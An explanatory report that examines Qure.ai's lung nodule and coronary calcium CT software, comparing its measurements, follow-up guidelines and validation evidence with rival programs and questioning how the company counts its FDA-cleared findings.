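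These are medians, so half the nodules had larger errors. Volume was the most accurate of the three measurements, even though its percentage error was the largest. Volume depends on the cube of the diameter, so a volume that is 20.7% too high corresponds to a diameter only 6.5% too high. Volume may be more accurate partly because it uses every voxel in the nodule, while a diameter depends on two points at its edge. Rounding may also have added to the diameter errors, since 11.1% and 14.3% are one-ninth and one-seventh, the errors that would result from measuring 9 mm and 7 mm nodules in whole millimetres and being 1 mm out.

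NinesMeasure, one of the program's two predicates, had similar errors of 11.3% for the long diameter and 13.1% for the short one. The two companies tested on different nodules, so the comparison is rough.

None of this can replace a test of qCT Lung. The new program handles nodules as small as 4 mm, where the same boundary error has a larger effect, and it has to find them without a user pointing to them.

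### Measuring growth

Doctors often learn more from a second scan than from the first, because cancers tend to grow steadily while old scars stay the same. *Qure.ai launches FDA-cleared AI solution for advanced lung nodule quantification* (2024) presents qCT LN Quant partly as a way to track nodule growth. The program calculates the volume doubling time (VDT), the time a nodule would take to double in volume if it kept growing at the same rate.

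If a nodule has volume V₁ on the first scan and V₂ on a second scan *t* days later, steady growth means that V₂ = V₁ × 2^(t/VDT). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

VDT = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(V₂/V₁)

A nodule that grows from 180 to 240 mm³ in 90 days has a VDT of 90 × 0.693 ÷ 0.288, or about 217 days. Its diameter would increase by only 0.7 mm, from 7.0 to 7.7 mm. That increase is smaller than the program's median error for the long diameter, which is why doctors who want to detect growth early prefer to compare volumes.

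Many doctors treat a VDT below 400 days as suspicious. Measurement errors can push a nodule to the wrong side of that mark, as these examples show for two scans 90 days apart:

| What the nodule is doing | Measurement error | Apparent VDT |
|---|---|---|
| Not growing | Second volume 20.7% too high | 332 days |
| Not growing | Both volumes 20.7% too high | No growth |
| Not growing | First 20.7% too low, second 20.7% too high | 149 days |
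| Doubling every 200 days | Second volume 20.7% too low | 780 days |

In the first example, a single error of typical size makes a harmless nodule look suspicious. The last example is more dangerous, because a fast-growing nodule appears to be growing slowly.

Errors that occur on both scans cancel out, since the formula depends only on the ratio of the volumes. A program that always draws the boundary slightly too wide will therefore measure growth better than it measures size. The errors cancel best when the hospital takes both scans in the same way. Qure.ai told users of qCT LN Quant to keep the same scan settings at follow-up, and warned that it could not otherwise assure accurate results.

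Waiting longer between scans also helps. If the second scan comes after a year instead of 90 days, the error in the first example gives an apparent VDT of about 1,345 days, far from the suspicious range. But a real cancer would then have a year to grow. Doctors can also ignore small changes, and under the British Thoracic Society's 2015 guidelines they count an increase in volume as growth only if it is at least 25%. That rule would prevent the false alarm in the first example but not the one in the third, where the volume appears to rise by 52%.

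Qure.ai did not report a separate test of doubling times, reasoning that the formula uses volumes it had already validated. But it had compared each volume with the radiologists' outline of the same scan, so the results don't show how much of the error would cancel when two scans of one patient are compared. Neither Pennic nor Hall mentions doubling times or comparison with earlier scans among qCT Lung's functions.

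### From size to follow-up

In the United States, doctors mostly use two sets of rules to decide what to do about a nodule. The Fleischner Society, an international group of chest imaging specialists, publishes guidelines for nodules found by chance. Lung-RADS, from the American College of Radiology, is for people having lung cancer screening. qCT LN Quant has calculators for both and refers to the 2017 Fleischner guidelines and the 2022 version of Lung-RADS. For a single solid nodule on a first scan, they recommend the following:

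| Average diameter | Found by chance (Fleischner 2017) | Found in screening (Lung-RADS 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 mm | No routine follow-up; optional CT at 12 months for high-risk patients | Next yearly scan |
| 6 to 8 mm | CT at 6–12 months; a further CT at 18–24 months for high-risk patients, and to be considered for others | CT at 6 months (if under 8 mm) |
| Over 8 mm | Consider CT at 3 months, a PET/CT scan or a biopsy | CT at 3 months from 8 mm; further tests, possibly including a biopsy, from 15 mm |

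The average is between the long and short diameters. A PET/CT scan shows how actively tissue takes up sugar, which many cancers do quickly.

The Fleischner guidelines apply to the woman who had a CT for her cough, because her doctor wasn't screening for cancer. They recommend another CT in 6 to 12 months for her 7 mm nodule. If qCT Lung's error were 11.1%, it would measure her nodule as anything from 6.2 to 7.8 mm, and the recommendation would stay the same. But the same error could make an 8 mm nodule measure 8.9 mm, which the guidelines round to 9 mm, and that patient might have a PET scan or biopsy instead of waiting.

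A nodule's description also affects follow-up. Under the Fleischner guidelines, a spiculated edge is one reason to treat a patient as high-risk, along with smoking and older age. In Lung-RADS, radiologists can move a nodule that already needs early follow-up into a more urgent category if it is spiculated. A nodule with a benign pattern of calcium, such as calcification throughout, needs no special follow-up under either system.

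Texture can also change the follow-up schedule. If the woman's 7 mm nodule were ground-glass, the Fleischner guidelines would recommend a CT at 6–12 months to see whether it was still there, then one every two years until five years. If it were part-solid, they would recommend the first CT at 3–6 months and, if the nodule persisted with a small solid part, one every year for five years. A wrong texture label could affect her care more than a one-millimetre error in size.

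For later screening scans, Lung-RADS defines growth as an increase of more than 1.5 mm in average diameter within 12 months. An increase of 1.5 mm over a full year corresponds to a doubling time of about 434 days for a 7 mm nodule, close to the 400-day mark, and about 885 days for a 15 mm nodule. Large nodules can therefore meet the definition while growing much more slowly.

### Whether describing a nodule is diagnosis

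qCT Lung's clearance for diagnosis could suggest that the program tells doctors whether a nodule is cancer. Neither Pennic nor Hall mentions a cancer score, only descriptions and measurements.

That may be enough in regulatory terms. Regulation 892.2090, as reproduced in Innolitics' *Median LCS (internal name) / eyonis LCS (trade name) (1.0)*, covers software for the "detection, localization, and characterization" of lesions and other findings, and doesn't require an estimate of how likely cancer is. Describing a nodule as solid and spiculated is a form of characterisation, and doctors use those features to decide what to do next. But the description is only evidence for a diagnosis, because the same nodule could be a cancer or a scar, and doctors usually need a tissue sample to tell.

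Two programs that the FDA cleared in early 2026 go further. RevealAI-Lung, from RevealDx, gives a nodule a score from 0 to 1. A higher score means the nodule looks more like ones that turned out to be cancer. The radiologist clicks on the nodule, and the program calculates thousands of features from the image around it. A machine learning model trained on data from patients in a large American screening trial then combines these features into the score. The program also displays how many benign and malignant nodules in its database had similar scores, because a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of cancer.

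Optellum's program, RevealAI-Lung's predicate, instead feeds a cube of the scan straight into a convolutional network, which learns its own features, and converts the result into a score from 1 to 10. eyonis LCS also scores nodules from 1 to 10 and gives the cancer rate for each score in a reference population, but it finds the nodules itself.

A description is easier to check than a score. A radiologist who doubts that a nodule is spiculated can look at its edge, but has no comparable way to check a score built from thousands of features. But a description leaves the radiologist to weigh the features, which may be where software could help most.

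The distinction between measuring and diagnosing is unclear. Qure.ai stated that qCT LN Quant was not for diagnosing any disease, yet it includes the Brock calculator, which estimates the chance that a nodule is cancer. The program fills in the nodule's diameter, and the doctor enters the other information, such as the patient's age and sex. The FDA cleared qCT LN Quant as measuring software. Fujifilm's program also measures nodules, but its indications for use exclude using it to distinguish benign nodules from malignant ones.

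Another reason to be cautious about the word "diagnosis" in qCT Lung's clearance is that 892.2090 requires a company to show that its software improves readers' "detection and/or diagnostic performance". Qure.ai could have met that requirement by showing that radiologists found more nodules with qCT Lung, even if they were no better at judging them.

### What tests of similar programs found

Fujifilm tested its detection program on 300 screening scans, 100 with at least one nodule and 200 without. Three chest radiologists decided by majority where the nodules were. The software found 78.3% of them (95% confidence interval 71.0% to 84.8%) and made an average of 0.76 false marks per scan.

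Fifteen chest radiologists also read the scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. With the software, their AUC rose from 0.768 to 0.835, or from 0.723 to 0.800 on a version of the measure that also requires the right location. They were also about 46 seconds faster per scan. This is good evidence that detection software can help even specialists, despite the false marks. But the test used archived scans, a third of which had nodules, and the radiologists' habits could change after months of dismissing marks in routine work.

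Fujifilm reported a Dice coefficient of 0.81 for segmentation, which is relevant to measurement. A coefficient of 1 means perfect overlap with the reference outline, and 0 means none. If the software and the experts each outlined 100 voxels, 81 voxels would be in both outlines.

RevealDx tested whether software helps radiologists judge nodules when size doesn't distinguish malignant from benign ones. It used 108 cases of nodules found by chance, half malignant and half benign, matched so that the malignant nodules averaged 9.2 mm and the benign ones 9.1 mm. Ten radiologists estimated the chance of cancer in each case twice, 28 days apart, once with the score and once without.

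With the score, the ten radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.538, barely better than chance, to 0.719. Three had AUCs below 0.5 without it, and every radiologist improved with it, by between 0.106 and 0.258. When an estimate of at least 5% counted as suspicious, sensitivity rose from 68% to 82% and specificity from 34% to 47%.

The gain is large partly because the test removed nodule size, the clue radiologists normally rely on most. When they read with the software, they saw only the image and the score, without a smoking history or earlier scans. The score would probably add less in practice, where radiologists know the nodule's size and the patient's history. In Optellum's reader study, the AUC started much higher, at 0.819, and rose to 0.888. RevealDx also tested its software alone on 675 patients from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the AUC was above 0.8 in each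 of the three groups.

eyonis LCS is the closest published comparison for qCT Lung, since it both finds and assesses nodules of 4 to 30 mm. Its predicate was Transpara, a program for breast images, so nearly all the useful evidence comes from Median's own two studies.

In the first, Median ran the software alone on low-dose scans of 1,147 people with a history of smoking, 342 of whom had cancer. It reached an AUC of 0.904. At the chosen threshold, it had a sensitivity of 84.5%, a specificity of 80.3% and 0.271 false marks per scan. That last figure isn't directly comparable with Fujifilm's 0.76, because Fujifilm tested how well its software found nodules of any kind. Median tested for cancer, so a harmless nodule with a low score didn't count as a false mark.

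Median confirmed cancers with tissue samples and counted other nodules as benign if they had been stable for at least 12 months. That is rather short for slow-growing cancers, since a 7 mm cancer with a doubling time of 800 days would reach only about 7.8 mm in a year, and a radiologist could easily call it stable. RevealDx required two years of follow-up for nodules without a tissue diagnosis.

In the second study, 16 American radiologists read scans from 480 patients in blocks of 120, with and without the software. The results were modest:

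| Measure | Without eyonis LCS | With eyonis LCS | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.828 | 0.843 | +0.016 (0.003 to 0.029) |
| Sensitivity | 92.5% | 93.8% | +1.3 points (−1.5 to 4.0) |
| Specificity | 49.5% | 53.6% | +4.1 points (0.3 to 8.0) |

The study suggests that radiologists raised fewer false alarms with the software. Of every 100 patients without cancer, they would have called about 46 back early with it, compared with 51 without it. They also agreed more often about what to do next, which matters because a patient's follow-up shouldn't depend on who reads the scan. The study doesn't show that they caught more cancers with the software, since the change in sensitivity could easily be chance.

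The software alone had a higher AUC than the radiologists did with its help. Part of the gap may come from the different sets of patients. The radiologists may also have given the scores too little weight.

AuntMinnie's *Median secures U.S. FDA clearance for eyonis lung cancer screening software* gives much better figures from the company, with a sensitivity of 93.3%, a specificity of 92.4% and a negative predictive value of 99.9%, meaning that 99.9% of patients with a negative result do not have cancer. These figures are consistent only if about 1.4% of the patients had cancer. That rate is plausible for screening but far below the 30% in Median's 1,147-patient test, so the figures probably come from another data set or a recalculation. The article also gives a false positive rate of one per 1,000 exams, which can't be right, because a specificity of 92.4% means 76 false positives per 1,000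 people without cancer. Median may have meant that one in 1,000 negative results is wrong, which would match the negative predictive value.

Median's FDA summary reports a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 80.3%. If 100 of 10,000 people screened at a clinic had cancer, software with those figures would flag about 85 of them, along with about 1,950 people without cancer. Only about one in 24 people flagged would have cancer.

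## How qCT CAC scores calcium in the heart's arteries

qCT CAC gives a total score, one of four risk groups and an amount for each main artery. All three probably come from the Agatston score, the standard measure of coronary calcium. Pennic and Hall mention only an overall calcium score, but most rival programs report the Agatston score or groups derived from it.

As with qCT Lung, the FDA's summary does not appear to be public yet. Neither article gives the boundaries between the four groups. It is also unclear which regulation covers qCT CAC. Measuring software usually falls under 892.2050, and Innolitics lists AI-CVD, a rival program from HeartLung Corporation, there. But the FDA has put several other calcium programs under 892.1750, the regulation for CT scanners. Companies tested several of those programs by comparing the software's results with a reference answer, without checking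 whether doctors did better with it.

### The Agatston method

Arthur Agatston, an American cardiologist, and his colleagues published the method in 1990. It uses Hounsfield units (HU), in which blood without contrast dye is roughly 40. On each slice of the scan, the person or program doing the scoring takes four steps:

1. Select the parts of the coronary arteries that measure at least 130 HU, the usual cut-off for calcium.
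2. Measure the area of each deposit in mm², usually ignoring specks smaller than 1 mm².
3. Give each deposit a weight according to its brightest point: 1 for 130–199 HU, 2 for 200–299, 3 for 300–399 and 4 for 400 or more.
4. Multiply the area by the weight.

The total score is the sum of the results over all deposits and all slices. Suppose a scan shows two deposits, each on a single slice:

| Artery | Area | Brightest point | Weight | Score |
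|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left anterior descending | 8 mm² | 250 HU | 2 | 16 |
| Right coronary | 5 mm² | 420 HU | 4 | 20 |
| Total | | | | 36 |

The smaller deposit contributes more to the total because it is denser. A report that scores each artery separately would show 16 for one and 20 for the other.

A deposit that runs through several slices is scored on each one. If the first deposit continued onto the next slice, with an area of 6 mm² and a peak of 210 HU, it would add 12, bringing the total to 48. The score therefore depends on slice thickness. The method assumes 3 mm slices, and a program that reads 1 mm slices has to scale its result down because the same deposit appears on about three times as many slices.

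Deciding which bright spots are in a coronary artery is harder than calculating the score, because bone and calcium in the heart valves or the wall of the aorta also exceed 130 HU. Bunkerhill Health, an American company with several calcium programs, uses a deep learning network to mark the calcium and a fixed formula to turn the marks into a score, according to Innolitics' *Bunkerhill Contrast CAC*. If the network mistook calcium in the mitral valve for part of the nearby circumflex artery, the formula would add it to the score.

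### Calcium in each artery

Coronary calcium reports usually cover four arteries: the left main, its two branches (the left anterior descending and the circumflex) and the right coronary artery. Pennic doesn't list which arteries qCT CAC covers.

Two patients with the same total score of 120 can have different risks. One might have all the calcium in the left main artery, which supplies most of the heart's main pumping chamber, while the other might have small deposits spread over three arteries. A blockage in the left main would cut off blood to far more muscle, so the distribution adds some information to the total.

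Assigning calcium to the right artery is harder than adding it up. The left main is short, and no visible border separates it from its branches, so a deposit at the junction could belong to the left main or a branch. TeraRecon, an American imaging software company, compared its program's outlines of the arteries with three experts' outlines in 422 patients. According to Innolitics' *TeraRecon Cardiovascular.Calcification.CT*, the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap, was above 0.80 for all four arteries. But the program is for dedicated calcium scans, which show the arteries much more sharply than a routine chest CT does.

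### The four risk groups

The usual boundaries are these:

| Agatston score | Amount of calcium |
|---|---|
| 0 | None detected |
| 1–99 | Mild |
| 100–399 | Moderate |
| 400 or more | Severe |

Some systems start the top group at 300, so a patient with a score of 350 would be in the top group at one hospital and the second-highest at another. AuntMinnie's *FDA clears updated software by Nanox.AI* reported that HealthCCSng, the rival program from Zebra Medical Vision (now Nanox.AI), lets users adjust the category settings. Until Qure.ai publishes its boundaries, a doctor can't assume that qCT CAC's four groups match those in a guideline.

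Zero is the most useful boundary for many patients, because people with no detectable calcium generally have a low risk of a heart attack over the next several years. The first version of HealthCCSng did not have a boundary at zero.

"Risk group" is also a slightly misleading name, since the groups are based only on calcium, which is one part of a patient's risk. A score of 90 would put both a 45-year-old woman and an 80-year-old man in the second group, though it is unusual at her age and unremarkable at his. Some programs adjust for this. ClearRead CT CAC, from the American company Riverain Technologies, also reports an "arterial age", according to Innolitics. Neither Pennic nor Hall mentions such an output for qCT CAC.

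For the woman with the cough, a moderate amount of calcium would mean a score between 100 and 399. Her doctor would still need her age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history to estimate her risk.

### Why a routine chest CT is harder to score

A gated scan captures the heart during the part of each beat when it moves least, while a routine scan like the woman's captures it at any point in the beat. The coronary arteries may move several millimetres while the scanner collects the data for one slice.

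This motion smears each deposit, dimming its peak and spreading its edges. The Agatston weights make the score very sensitive to the dimming. A 10 mm² deposit with a peak of 310 HU scores 30. If blurring lowers the peak by 6%, to 290 HU, and the area stays the same, the score falls by a third, to 20.

Blurring can also raise the score. Suppose a very dense deposit has an area of 10 mm² and a peak of 700 HU, and motion spreads it over 14 mm² with a peak of 500 HU. The weight is 4 in both cases, so the score rises from 40 to 56. Because blurring raises some scores and lowers others, a program can't correct the errors by adding a fixed percentage.

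Thick slices can hide calcium, as they can hide small nodules, because the scanner averages everything within a slice. Suppose a deposit 1 mm thick measures 400 HU and the tissue around it measures 40 HU. On a 3 mm slice, the average is (400 + 40 + 40) ÷ 3, or 160 HU, and the deposit counts as calcium. On a 5 mm slice, the average is 112 HU and the deposit isn't counted. If this were the patient's only deposit, the thicker slices would give a score of zero.

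Programs differ in the maximum slice thickness they accept. Innolitics gives a limit of 3 mm for HealthCCSng, and ClearRead CT CAC has the same limit, while Bunkerhill's programs for routine scans accept slices of up to 5 mm. A higher limit lets a hospital analyse more of its old scans, but small deposits are most likely to be missed on the additional, thicker-slice scans.

Routine scans can also be noisy, particularly low-dose scans for lung cancer screening. Noise is random variation in brightness between points. A point in soft tissue at 40 HU will exceed 130 HU about once in 300,000 times if the noise has a standard deviation of 20 HU, and about once in 740 times if the standard deviation is 30 HU. Ignoring specks smaller than 1 mm² removes most of these false deposits, but noise can still brighten the brightest point of a real deposit enough to give the deposit a higher weight.

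Calcium scores also depend on how a computer turns the scanner's measurements into an image. Park (2026), in *Feasibility of deep learning-based image reconstruction using TrueFidelity for coronary calcium scoring*, compared reconstruction methods on heart CTs from 113 patients. A deep learning method from the scanner maker GE gave scores 14.5 points lower on average than the traditional method. For 95% of patients, the difference was between 81.1 points lower and 52.1 points higher. Four patients moved to a lower risk group, and the other 109 stayed in the same group. Some patients' scores may therefore fall after a hospital upgrades its reconstruction software, even if their arteries haven't changed.

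The usual method doesn't work on scans with contrast dye, which doctors inject into a vein to make blood vessels stand out. The dye can raise the blood in the coronary arteries well above 130 HU, so the threshold would select the blood as well as the calcium. Many routine chest CTs use dye, and neither article reports whether qCT CAC accepts those scans.

### How often the risk group changes

The most demanding test of a program for routine scans is to compare its result with that from a gated scan of the same patient. Bunkerhill tested its iCAC program on 762 pairs of CT studies from nine sites, according to Innolitics. The program assigned the same risk group as the reference in 79.7% of pairs and a different one in the other 155.

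Bunkerhill had set its pass mark at 73%, so the program could have passed even if it put more than a quarter of patients in the wrong group. The positive predictive value, the share of patients placed in a group who belonged there, ranged from 68.1% to 90.1% across the four groups.

Some of this disagreement comes from variation between scans rather than from the software. Two gated scans of the same patient rarely give exactly the same score, and a tiny difference can move a patient with a score near 100 into another group. A fair comparison would include how often patients change groups between two gated scans.

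Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) developed AI-CAC to score coronary calcium on routine chest CT scans, using images from 98 VA medical centres. Raffi Hagopian and colleagues tested the program on 795 patients who had also had a gated scan within a year. It was 89.4% accurate at identifying whether calcium was present and 87.3% accurate at identifying whether the score was above or below 100, according to MedImaging's *AI Detects Hidden Heart Disease in Existing CT Chest Scans*.

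Those percentages are higher than Bunkerhill's 79.7%, but they come from an easier test. AI-CAC sorted patients into two groups, above or below one boundary at a time, while iCAC sorted them into four. Accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. If 75% of a sample had calcium, a program that reported calcium in everyone would be 75% accurate.

*Automated coronary calcium scoring using deep learning with multicenter external validation* used a similar design, with paired gated and routine scans from four health systems. It describes separate models for the two kinds of scan, with the routine model trained on scores from gated scans. The network could then learn how a blurred deposit corresponds to its true score, which it couldn't learn from a person's outline of the blurred image.

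Other companies have used an easier reference. Imbio, an American lung imaging company, compared its program's risk categories with those of trained technologists on 500 chest CT series. It reported a kappa of 0.907 (95% confidence interval 0.895 to 0.920), according to Innolitics' *CAC Software*. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance alone to 1 for perfect agreement, so 0.907 is very good. But if the technologists read the same routine scans as the software, they would have missed any deposit that motion had blurred away, and their scores would have matched the software's even though both were too low.

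A high figure for qCT CAC would therefore mean little without the reference. The program accepts both kinds of scan, so it also needs separate results for each. An average could hide poor performance on routine chest CTs, the kind the woman with the cough and most other patients would have.

### Predicting heart attacks and death

A score can put some patients in the wrong group and still be good at predicting who will have a heart attack. Most of these patients are presumably placed in a neighbouring group, so patients with high scores are still, on average, at higher risk than those with low scores.

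A study in *Circulation* found that routine chest CTs predicted cardiovascular events about as well as gated scans did, as AuntMinnie reported. Participants with moderate calcium developed coronary heart disease at 2.67 times the rate of the comparison group (the hazard ratio), and those with severe calcium at 5.22 times the rate. If 3% of the comparison group developed the disease over ten years, about 8% of people with moderate calcium and 15% of those with severe calcium would develop it.

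The ratios for cardiovascular disease as a whole were lower, at 1.32 and 2.89, as expected, since it also includes strokes and other conditions that don't begin in the coronary arteries. A moderate score is therefore a much better warning of heart disease than of cardiovascular disease in general.

Software can match manual scoring at predicting cardiovascular events. AuntMinnie's *AI predicts cardiovascular risk on routine chest CT* covered an earlier study in which an AI program's scores predicted these events with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.75 for manual scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.544). Both methods were only moderately good at predicting events.

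AI-CAC provides some of the best evidence on deaths. Hagopian and colleagues found that 60.2% of veterans with a score above 400 died within ten years, compared with 25.4% of those with a score of zero (hazard ratio 3.49). Xi (2026) rated the evidence as level 2, or "Good", in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based coronary calcium quantification successfully identified patients who could benefit*.

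These deaths were from any cause. A quarter of the veterans with no detectable calcium died within the decade, so many of them must have been old or seriously ill with something else. Calcium builds up with age and is more common in smokers, who die more often of lung cancer and other diseases, so the score may have predicted death partly because it reflects age and smoking.

Mass General Brigham also emphasised the program's value for predicting heart attacks. In the study, 63.8% of the high-score group and 33.5% of the zero group had a first heart attack or first stroke, or died. Deaths make up most of the combined figure for the high-score group, 60.2% of whom died, so it gives little separate information about heart attacks.

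The researchers then simulated a screening programme by running AI-CAC on 8,052 low-dose lung scans. It gave 3,091 people, or 38%, a score above 400. Cardiologists looked at the scans of 531 of them and judged that 527 would benefit from cholesterol-lowering treatment. These people were at the top end of the scale, and lung cancer screening is for older people with a long history of smoking, so many would have qualified for treatment on their age and smoking history alone. The number who were not already taking it is more useful than the number who would benefit.

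Veterans are also older and more often male than the general public, a limitation Hagopian acknowledged in *AI spots heart disease warning signs in routine chest scans*. Women tend to develop coronary calcium later than men, so results from a mostly male group could differ from those for patients like the woman with the cough.

American doctors can estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke with the PREVENT equations, which use facts such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Adding a calcium score may modestly improve those predictions, according to *Addition of CAC to PREVENT-ASCVD Equations May Improve Predictive Utility* (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026), published on 27 August. Northwestern University's *Assessing the Benefit of Heart Calcium Scans* (2026), published four days later, suggested that a dedicated calcium scan may be most valuable only for a specific group of patients.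 The two articles may describe the same study, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

A modest average improvement in prediction can still make a large difference for some patients. The score will rarely change the decision for patients whose other risk factors already make treatment clearly right or clearly unnecessary, and it matters most for those in between. A dedicated scan costs money and adds radiation, while qCT CAC can use a scan the patient has already had, so even a small gain in prediction might justify using it.

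### Rival programs

AuntMinnie put the number of routine chest CTs in the United States at 19 million a year. Companies have been trying to measure calcium on them for some time:

| Program | FDA decision | Scans | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCCSng (Zebra, now Nanox.AI) | 2021 | Routine | Three groups; a later version adds a zero group and a numerical score |
| iCAC (Bunkerhill) | April 2023 | Routine | Agatston score and four groups |
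| CAC Software (Imbio) | June 2023 | Routine | Scores by artery and a risk category |
| CAC (gated) (Bunkerhill) | September 2024 | Gated | Presence and quantity of calcium |
| ClearRead CT CAC (Riverain) | December 2024 | Routine | Agatston scores in total and by artery, risk category and arterial age |
| AI-CVD (HeartLung) | December 2025 | Routine and heart scans | Calcium score, plus nine other modules |
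| Contrast CAC (Bunkerhill) | March 2026 | Routine, with dye | Volume of calcium in mm³ |
| qCT CAC (Qure.ai) | Not public | Routine and gated | Total score, four groups and calcium by artery |

HeartLung announced AI-CVD's clearance in January 2026, but the FDA had cleared it on 19 December. Its other modules cover calcium in the heart valves and aortic wall, as well as bone density, according to DAIC (2026), a cardiology trade magazine. qCT CAC has a much narrower scope. HeartLung tested the calcium module against manual measurements on 913 consecutive scans from community imaging centres. The sample is large and realistic, but it consisted of dedicated calcium screening scans, so the test provides little evidence of accuracy on routine chest CTs.

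Bunkerhill's Contrast CAC is designed to handle scans with dye. It reports a calcium volume instead of an Agatston score, which also avoids the sudden jumps that the score's weights cause. In its main test, it detected calcium with a sensitivity of 95.7% (95% confidence interval 92.4% to 99.1%) and a specificity of 92.9% (88.2% to 97.6%).

The program was less accurate at locating and measuring the calcium. It marked 75.5% of the calcified regions in the reference answer, and 81.4% of the regions it marked were correct. A program can miss a quarter of the deposits and still be right about nearly every patient, because most people with calcium have more than one deposit and finding one is enough to show that they have calcium.

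For 95% of patients, the program's volume measurements differed from the reference by −249 to +198 mm³, so a patient with a true volume of 250 mm³ could get a result anywhere from almost zero to nearly 450 mm³. The summary gives the average difference as 25.41 mm³, but the midpoint of the range is −25.4 mm³. The summary is probably missing a minus sign, which would mean the program slightly underestimates calcium volume on average.

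Bunkerhill also ran a smaller test on 50 patients who had scans both with and without dye. The range in that test was much narrower, from −77 to +68 mm³. It is unclear why the two tests differ so much, but the patients in the smaller one may have had less calcium, which leaves less room for error.

None of the qCT CAC functions that Pennic and Hall describe is new. iCAC already gave a score and four groups on routine scans, and Imbio's program reported calcium by artery. Bunkerhill has separate programs for gated and routine scans, but 4DMedical, the Australian company that owns Imbio, already advertises a cleared program that accepts both and reports each artery separately (*SaaS Software*).

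Pairing calcium scoring with nodule detection isn't new either, since Riverain sells software for both. A hospital that already uses Qure.ai's products may find it easier to add qCT CAC than to buy from another company, but that is a commercial advantage. qCT CAC would be a medical advance if it were more accurate on routine scans, for example if its risk group matched the gated scan's in clearly more than the 79.7% of patients that Bunkerhill reported for iCAC in 2023.

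## What the company counts as a finding and a site

In its announcement, Qure.ai emphasized its totals of more than 40 findings and more than 250 US sites over anything new in qCT Lung or qCT CAC. The company chose these units, so the totals mean little unless readers know what it counts as a finding or a site.

### Clearances, products, indications and findings

A clearance is one FDA decision on one 510(k) submission. A product is whatever the company sells under one name. The FDA uses "indications" to mean a device's indications for use, and it encloses one indications-for-use statement with each clearance letter, however many things the device detects. Qure.ai counts in its own unit, the finding, and one device can report several.

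The FDA does not appear to count findings. Its database record for qER-CTA, the stroke program, includes the device's name, type and regulation, the dates, the decision and whether an outside organisation took part in the review, but it has no field for findings. The phrase "40 FDA-cleared findings" therefore means that the FDA cleared some devices and that Qure.ai counts 40 things those devices report.

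Qure.ai has used "clearance", "finding" and "indication" loosely. It announced qER-CTA, its eighth clearance, under the headline *Qure.ai continues its pace of US growth with 19th FDA clearance* (2025), but the text refers to 19 cleared "findings". In February 2026 the company gave its total in "indications", and by July it was using "findings" again.

In February 2024, Qure.ai counted four FDA clearances in the previous 18 months, according to Imaging Technology News' *Four FDA clearances and 61 EU MDR CE tags achieved for AI* (2024). The FDA had made only three decisions on Qure.ai's programs in that time. One of them covers two conditions, so the company may have counted it twice.

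### The FDA's decisions

The first nine decisions below come from the unofficial list *Qure.Ai Technologies*. The last two are the programs that the company announced in November.

| FDA decision | Program | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2020 | qER | Triages head CTs, for example for bleeding or a skull fracture |
| 30 July 2021 | qER-Quant | Measures structures on head CTs |
| 21 December 2021 | qXR-BT | Locates breathing tubes on chest X-rays |
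| 22 August 2023 | qXR-PTX-PE | Triages chest X-rays for pneumothorax (air around a lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around a lung) |
| 22 September 2023 | qXR-CTR | Compares the width of the heart with that of the chest on X-rays |
| 22 December 2023 | qXR-LN | Marks possible nodules on chest X-rays |
| 16 August 2024 | qCT LN Quant | Measures nodules that the user selects on chest CTs |
| 8 September 2025 | qER-CTA | Triages CTs of the head's arteries for a blockage that could cause a stroke |
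| 16 January 2026 | qXR-Detect | Marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays in six categories |
| Not public | qCT Lung | Finds, describes and measures nodules on chest CTs |
| Not public | qCT CAC | Measures coronary calcium on chest and heart CTs |

The list may miss decisions after May 2026, but no other clearance for Qure.ai is known since then. At the RSNA congress, the company also presented software that drafts chest X-ray reports. This software should not count toward the total because the company labelled it investigational and not FDA-cleared, according to Imaging Technology News' *Qure.ai to Introduce Care Coordination Platform, New AI Reporting Capability* (2026).

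### How 18 findings became 40

| Date | Company's total | FDA decisions by then |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 18 | 7 |
| October 2025 | 19 | 8 |
| February 2026 | 26 | 9 |
| July 2026 | 26 | 9 |
| 23 September 2026 | 36 | 10, if they include qCT Lung |
| 29–30 November 2026 | 40, or "more than 40" | 11 |

The total of 18 findings appeared in Radiology Business' *Radiology vendor Qure.ai completes $65M Series D funding round*. The company then counted about 2.6 findings per FDA decision, and it now counts about 3.6. Two decisions, on qXR-Detect and qCT Lung, account for 16 of the 22 findings added since September 2024.

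The FDA cleared qER-CTA between the first two counts, which explains the rise from 18 to 19. In *Qure.ai nets six new indications cleared by the FDA*, the company added six findings for qXR-Detect and gave a new total of 26 across nine products, although 19 plus six is 25. The extra finding could be the heart, which is a seventh category in Chest-CAD, the predicate for qXR-Detect. But Qure.ai's own release counts six, so the extra finding could equally come from a recount of an older product.

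qCT Lung's ten findings account for the rise from 26, still the total in July in *Qure.ai Strengthens North America Leadership Team to Accelerate US Expansion* (2026), to the 36 of late September. If nothing else changed, Qure.ai added all ten without taking off any that an earlier product already covered. Yet qCT LN Quant already measured nodule volume and four kinds of diameter, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Qure.ai's AI CT software* (2024).

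That leaves four findings between 36 and 40, and qCT CAC is the obvious source. The program has four risk groups and probably reports on four arteries, so either could account for the four. Counting the total score as well as the four arteries would add five findings and bring the count to 41, which would fit the "more than 40" that Pennic reported but not the 40 on the company's home page. Qure.ai's releases give only totals, so they don't show which items it counts.

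### Is a nodule's texture a finding?

A brain bleed and a skull fracture are separate findings because a patient can have either one without the other, and they need different treatment. A nodule's texture and volume are not separate in this way, because every nodule has both. If qCT Lung reports that a patient has a solid 7 mm nodule with a smooth edge and no calcium, the doctor learns several facts about one spot in the lung.

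Neither Pennic nor Hall lists the ten findings. One way to reach ten is to count the nodule itself, three textures, spiculation, calcification, volume and three diameters (long, short and average). This is a guess, but the functions in the two articles all concern nodules, so any list of ten has to count features of a nodule separately.

Counting each output separately is useful to someone checking the software, because a program can measure volume well but assess texture badly, so each output needs its own test. The count becomes a problem when the company adds those outputs to brain bleeds and fractures and presents the total as a measure of how much disease its products cover.

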